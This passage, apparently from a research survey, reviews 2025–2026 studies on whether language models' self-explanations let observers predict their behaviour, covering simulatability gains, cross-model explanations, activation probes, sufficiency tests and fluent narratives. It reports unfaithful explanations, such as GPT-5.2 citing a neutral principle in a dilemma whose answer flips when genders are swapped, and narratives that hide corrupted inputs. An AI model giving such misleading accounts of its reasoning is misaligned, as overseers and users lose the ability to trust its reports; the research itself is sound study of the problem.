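For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This is a normalized gain of 36.5% (10.8 / 29.6), meaning that the observers made over a third fewer prediction errors. It was the highest gain among the 18 models, and the lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B. Very small models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently do better.

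Part of the gain comes from reducing the observers' tendency to predict changes that don't occur. In cases where the target model's answer stayed the same, observers predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. An explanation that listed a few sensible reasons might reduce these errors without being true of the target model. Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with a different baseline.

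Stronger observers benefited less from explanations, which raised accuracy by 4.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B. The gain therefore depends on the observer as well as on what the explanation contains.

The averages also include serious failures. The normalized gain was 42.8% on a diabetes task but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, explaining that it shouldn't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across models, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction.

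Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that perfect explanations could give Qwen3-32B a normalized gain of at most 77.8%. Its actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that removing a comma from the input can change a model's output, and that asking for an explanation may affect the decision.

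### Explanations written by another model

A plausible explanation might help an observer whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The observers came from neither family. These are the normalized gains for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family of the target model | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
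|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

This is a good control. Both explanations support the same answer, so neither has an advantage from revealing it. Both come from capable models, so both can give the observer useful information about heart disease. The observers come from other model families, so they can't favour text from their own. Self-explanations still did better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that they contain some privileged information about the target model.

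But the other models' explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain. If observers start at about 72% accuracy, self-explanations lead to roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand than other models' explanations do. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasons that another capable model would also give.

An explainer other than the target model could achieve a normalized gain of 30% on a simulatability test without having studied the target. To show that the explainer learned something about the target, an evaluator should compare it with an equally capable model that has only answered the same question.

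Mayne and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the target model's inputs and outputs. The other models were explaining their own answers and had not studied how the target behaved on other inputs. An explainer that could query the target hundreds of times, like the one Liu and Yang used on clinical models, might predict the target's behaviour better than the target's own explanations do.

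It is also unclear why self-explanations have an advantage. In a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to observe its own reasoning, or may have learned facts about itself in training. Some of the models could also draw on reasoning they had written before answering, but the Gemma models write none and still had an advantage. The advantage could also arise without self-knowledge, since a model that gives a lot of weight to age when it judges patients may do the same when it writes about them.

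In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) also found that explanations help predict the answers of models that didn't write them. Their target models answered questions about a passage, and an observer used the reasoning behind one answer to predict the answer to another question about the same passage. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points when the target was Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when the targets were two other models.

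One of their examples shows why. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the observer at first predicted that the model would give a date. The model's reasoning stated that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The observer had learned a fact about the passage, which would help it predict any careful reader's answer.

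Models can also explain an answer by naming a change to the input that would reverse it, such as "I would have approved you if you lived in the north". Anyone can check this by making the change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between reversing the answer and keeping the change as small as possible. When not asked for a small change, models suggested changes so large that they were bound to reverse the answer, which reveals little about the point at which the answer switches.

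*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The suggested changes mostly stayed close to the original text, and the rate at which these changes reversed the answer rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. But a change can be close to the original without being the smallest that would work. Larger models may also just be better at the task, and so better at writing an input that should have a different answer.

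### Model-specific knowledge that agreement hides

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain privileged information about whether it will answer a question correctly, meaning information that another model's activations lack. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the target model's success from its activations as it read the question. They trained a second probe to predict the same thing from a different model's activations.

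Across all questions, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. This doesn't rule out that they contain special information, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

If the second probe could perfectly detect whether the other model will succeed, its predictions about the target would be right on 80% of factual questions without any information about the target. Knowledge specific to the target could improve predictions only on the remaining 20%. Averaging over all questions dilutes that improvement, and the other model's activations may be good enough on the other 80% to cancel it out.

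Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now gave better predictions than the other model's, for all three target models on all three datasets. On maths questions, they still gave no advantage. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they can recall, while any model's activations indicate how hard a maths problem is.

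The factual advantage was small. In a version of the test that added a larger model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original targets, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The test also favours the target's own probe, because a signal that the other model will succeed is always misleading about the target on these questions. However, this bias arises only if the other model has a signal about its own success, which would be a kind of model-specific knowledge. The results are correlational, so they don't show that the target uses the information when it answers.

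The same refinement could apply to the comparison between self-explanations and other models' explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the two models gave the same answer for the first patient, but they may also have given the same answer for most of the second patients. If so, the advantage of self-explanations may be larger where the models' answers differ.

### Whether an explanation is sufficient

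Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) uses a stricter standard, calling an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the output. Other inputs that fit a sufficient explanation should lead to the same output, or to the same probabilities for each output.

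Whether an explanation is sufficient to predict a model's output can depend on which inputs the evaluator considers. If the output varies among the inputs that fit the explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs but not for another.

Whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the data, even when the classifier stays the same. Of the bank's 50 borrowers with high incomes, the loan classifier approves the 45 in the north and refuses the five in the south, so "Approved because of a high income" is insufficient on these records. It would be sufficient in a city where everyone with a high income lived in the north. "Approved because of a northern postcode" is sufficient in both cities, because the classifier approves every northern applicant.

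An evaluator therefore has to choose the inputs, and there is no obvious way to choose them when the explanation is in ordinary English. Nguyen and colleagues have the model choose them in a measure called SCSuff. A language model first answers a question and explains its answer. It then reads only the explanation, writes other inputs that would fit it, and answers those. SCSuff compares the new answers with the original one.

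The explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better, even though this test should be easy because the inputs reflect the model's own expectations. This finding is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' positive results, since an explanation can remove a third of an observer's errors and still leave out much of what determines the answer.

A pass would be harder to interpret than a failure. If a language model approved the bank's applicants for having northern postcodes, and also assumed that high earners live in the north, it would write only northern applicants when asked for ones that fit the explanation "high income". It would then approve them all, and the false explanation would pass.

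Other tests change the features that an explanation mentions and check whether the output changes. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which applied such tests to eight models, cautions that the tests don't recover a model's internal computations. Simulatability doesn't recover them either. The postcode-list and house-price classifiers make the same decision for every applicant in the city, so any explanation would help an observer predict both equally well there, even if it correctly described only one of them.

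### Fluent narratives and confidence

An explanation may also make observers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short narratives based on the forecasts and their SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed. Similar narratives had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity in earlier work.

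The same two language models then acted as observers. In one experiment, they estimated how far each forecast was from the truth, choosing among four ranges of error. Some received the narrative for that week and others a narrative for a different week:

| Narrative | Accuracy | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

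The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Confidence rose with the right narrative and apparently also with the wrong one, although the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The data are consistent with this, but are too few to rule out that the right and wrong narratives affected confidence differently.

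In another experiment, the observers predicted whether changing the inputs would make the forecast rise, fall or stay about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time without a narrative and 57.9% with one, again a difference that could be due to chance. In both experiments, the observers also had the SHAP values, which the narratives mostly restated in prose, so the narratives could help only by making the same information easier to use. People who struggle to read the numbers might benefit more than language models did, or might be more easily swayed by fluent writing.

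The clearest effect of the narratives was to make observers worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some of the inputs, for example by making past electricity use unusually low in winter, and asked the observers which forecasts were reliable. The observers recognised 30% of the forecasts from corrupted inputs as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them. The narratives correctly described how the model had used the corrupted numbers, but included no warning that the numbers made no sense.
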